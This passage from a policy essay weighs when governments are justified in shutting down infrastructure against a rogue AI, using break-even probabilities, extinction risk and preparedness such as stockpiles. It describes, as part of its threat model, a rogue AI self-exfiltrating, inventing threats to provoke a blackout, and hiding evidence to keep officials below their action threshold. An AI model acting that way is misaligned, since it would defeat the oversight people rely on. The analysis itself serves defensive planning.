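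Under the rule, even that chance seems more than enough. If each of 8 billion lives counts as $1 million, *L* is $8 quadrillion. With nothing else changed, the broad shutdown then breaks even at a probability of about one in 46,000. If *L* is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any measure with a finite cost. Philosophers call a related problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is large enough to outweigh his doubt.

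The conclusion fails if the measure could also cause extinction. The secondary loss *S* is then as large as *L*, and the ordinary costs hardly matter. The break-even probability becomes approximately *r*/*e*, however much anyone values humanity's survival. If a nuclear pulse had a 10% chance of stopping the rogue AI and a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a war that killed everyone, the threat would have to be at least 1% likely to justify using it. Vermeer similarly argues that removing one threat to the US government's existence would do little good if the measure directly created another.

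This may help explain why Gruetzemacher demands very strong verification before a Class 2 shutdown, even though he reserves it for a threat to humanity as a whole. Suppose such a shutdown would kill one person in 20, carry a 1% risk of extinction and prevent 40% of the harm. If only the lives of people now alive count, the threat would have to be at least (0.05 + 0.01) / 0.4 = 15% likely to justify the shutdown. Some philosophers think extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. On that view, the deaths from the shutdown count for much less, and the required probability falls to about 0.01 / 0.4 = 2.5%. People who agree on every fact could therefore still disagree about whether the shutdown is justified.

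Some small probabilities are worth acting on. Airlines and regulators spend heavily to prevent crashes that are far less likely than one flight in 10,000. The response should depend on the evidence behind the estimate. Logs of a capable system copying itself to outside servers may justify a 1% estimate and a serious response. An unsupported story does not deserve the same treatment merely because it ends in extinction. Otherwise anyone, including a rogue AI that would benefit from a blackout, could cause a shutdown by inventing a bad enough threat.

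When the stakes are extreme, defenders should act on a lower probability of a threat, sometimes a much lower one. Extreme stakes support isolating suspicious systems on weak evidence and spending a lot on preparation. They are a much weaker reason for drastic measures that might cause a catastrophe, because defenders have to weigh the small chance of saving humanity against the small chance of destroying it.

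### Making shutdowns cheaper

Societies can also prepare before an incident to reduce the damage an aggressive defense would do. Besides food, Gruetzemacher gives priority to medicine and power. Local stocks of insulin and other essential drugs would let pharmacies keep serving patients for a while if deliveries stopped, and backup power would keep waterworks and clinics running without the grid. He says natural gas is a particular weakness in cold regions during winter, and notes that the public does not know whether US emergency plans could cope with a nationwide loss of infrastructure.

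Suppose such preparations halve the broad shutdown's own cost to $25 billion and reduce the chance of a secondary disaster from 5% to 2%. The total expected cost falls from $70 billion to $33 billion, and the break-even probability falls from 35% to about 17%. If a country has a 10% chance of needing such a shutdown in the next decade, the preparations are worth about $3.7 billion in advance, plus any benefit during storms and ordinary blackouts.

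Gruetzemacher also argues that resilience makes the threat of a shutdown more credible. A rogue AI has little reason to fear a power cut that would starve the country that orders it. If the AI knew that officials would not act below 35% certainty, it could try to keep them just below that threshold by hiding or spreading doubt. If the threshold were 17%, it would have to leave much less evidence. Such deterrence could work only on an AI that plans ahead and can judge how prepared its opponents are, so it would not help with accidents.

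Preparation can be useful even if no rogue AI ever appears. Jackson expects damaging accidents to become a regular part of using AI, and argues that countries able to withstand them will keep more of its benefits. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to very advanced AI, however it develops, and on keeping decision-makers' options open. A government that can cope without a network has the option of shutting it down as well as leaving it running.

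*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on another RAND paper, is more pessimistic about protecting the world in advance. It points out that human attackers have already defeated some of the safeguards RAND recommends, such as keeping computers disconnected from outside networks. It also warns that the work could take years and that few leaders are convinced it is needed. The objection about safeguards applies mainly to barriers that have to withstand a superintelligent attacker. It applies less to food stockpiles, though a rogue AI could disrupt deliveries from them. The objections about time and political support apply to both barriers and stockpiles.

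Cheaper shutdowns would justify more frequent use, though they may also tempt governments to use them too readily. If the total expected cost of a broad shutdown fell to $14 billion, the break-even probability would be 7%, so even an alarm with a 9% chance of being right would justify one. Defenders acting on such alarms would carry out about 11 shutdowns for each real incident they caught, at a cost of about $155 billion, to prevent $200 billion of harm.

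Shutdowns become a mistake if officials underestimate their costs, for example by overlooking missed medical care and lost wages. If each shutdown really costs $30 billion, the same 11 shutdowns cost about $333 billion, far more than the harm they prevent. Costs may also rise with repetition, as stocks run down and people stop complying. A government may also want a shutdown for other reasons, as Iran did in 2019, when its national network let it isolate protesters while keeping the banks running.

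Governments could guard against this by deciding before a crisis what evidence a shutdown requires, and by making each shutdown expire unless an independent body renews it. They could also compensate the people and businesses that a shutdown harms. Compensation would not make up for deaths, but the government that ordered the shutdown would pay much of its cost, and officials would find that cost harder to ignore when they next considered one.
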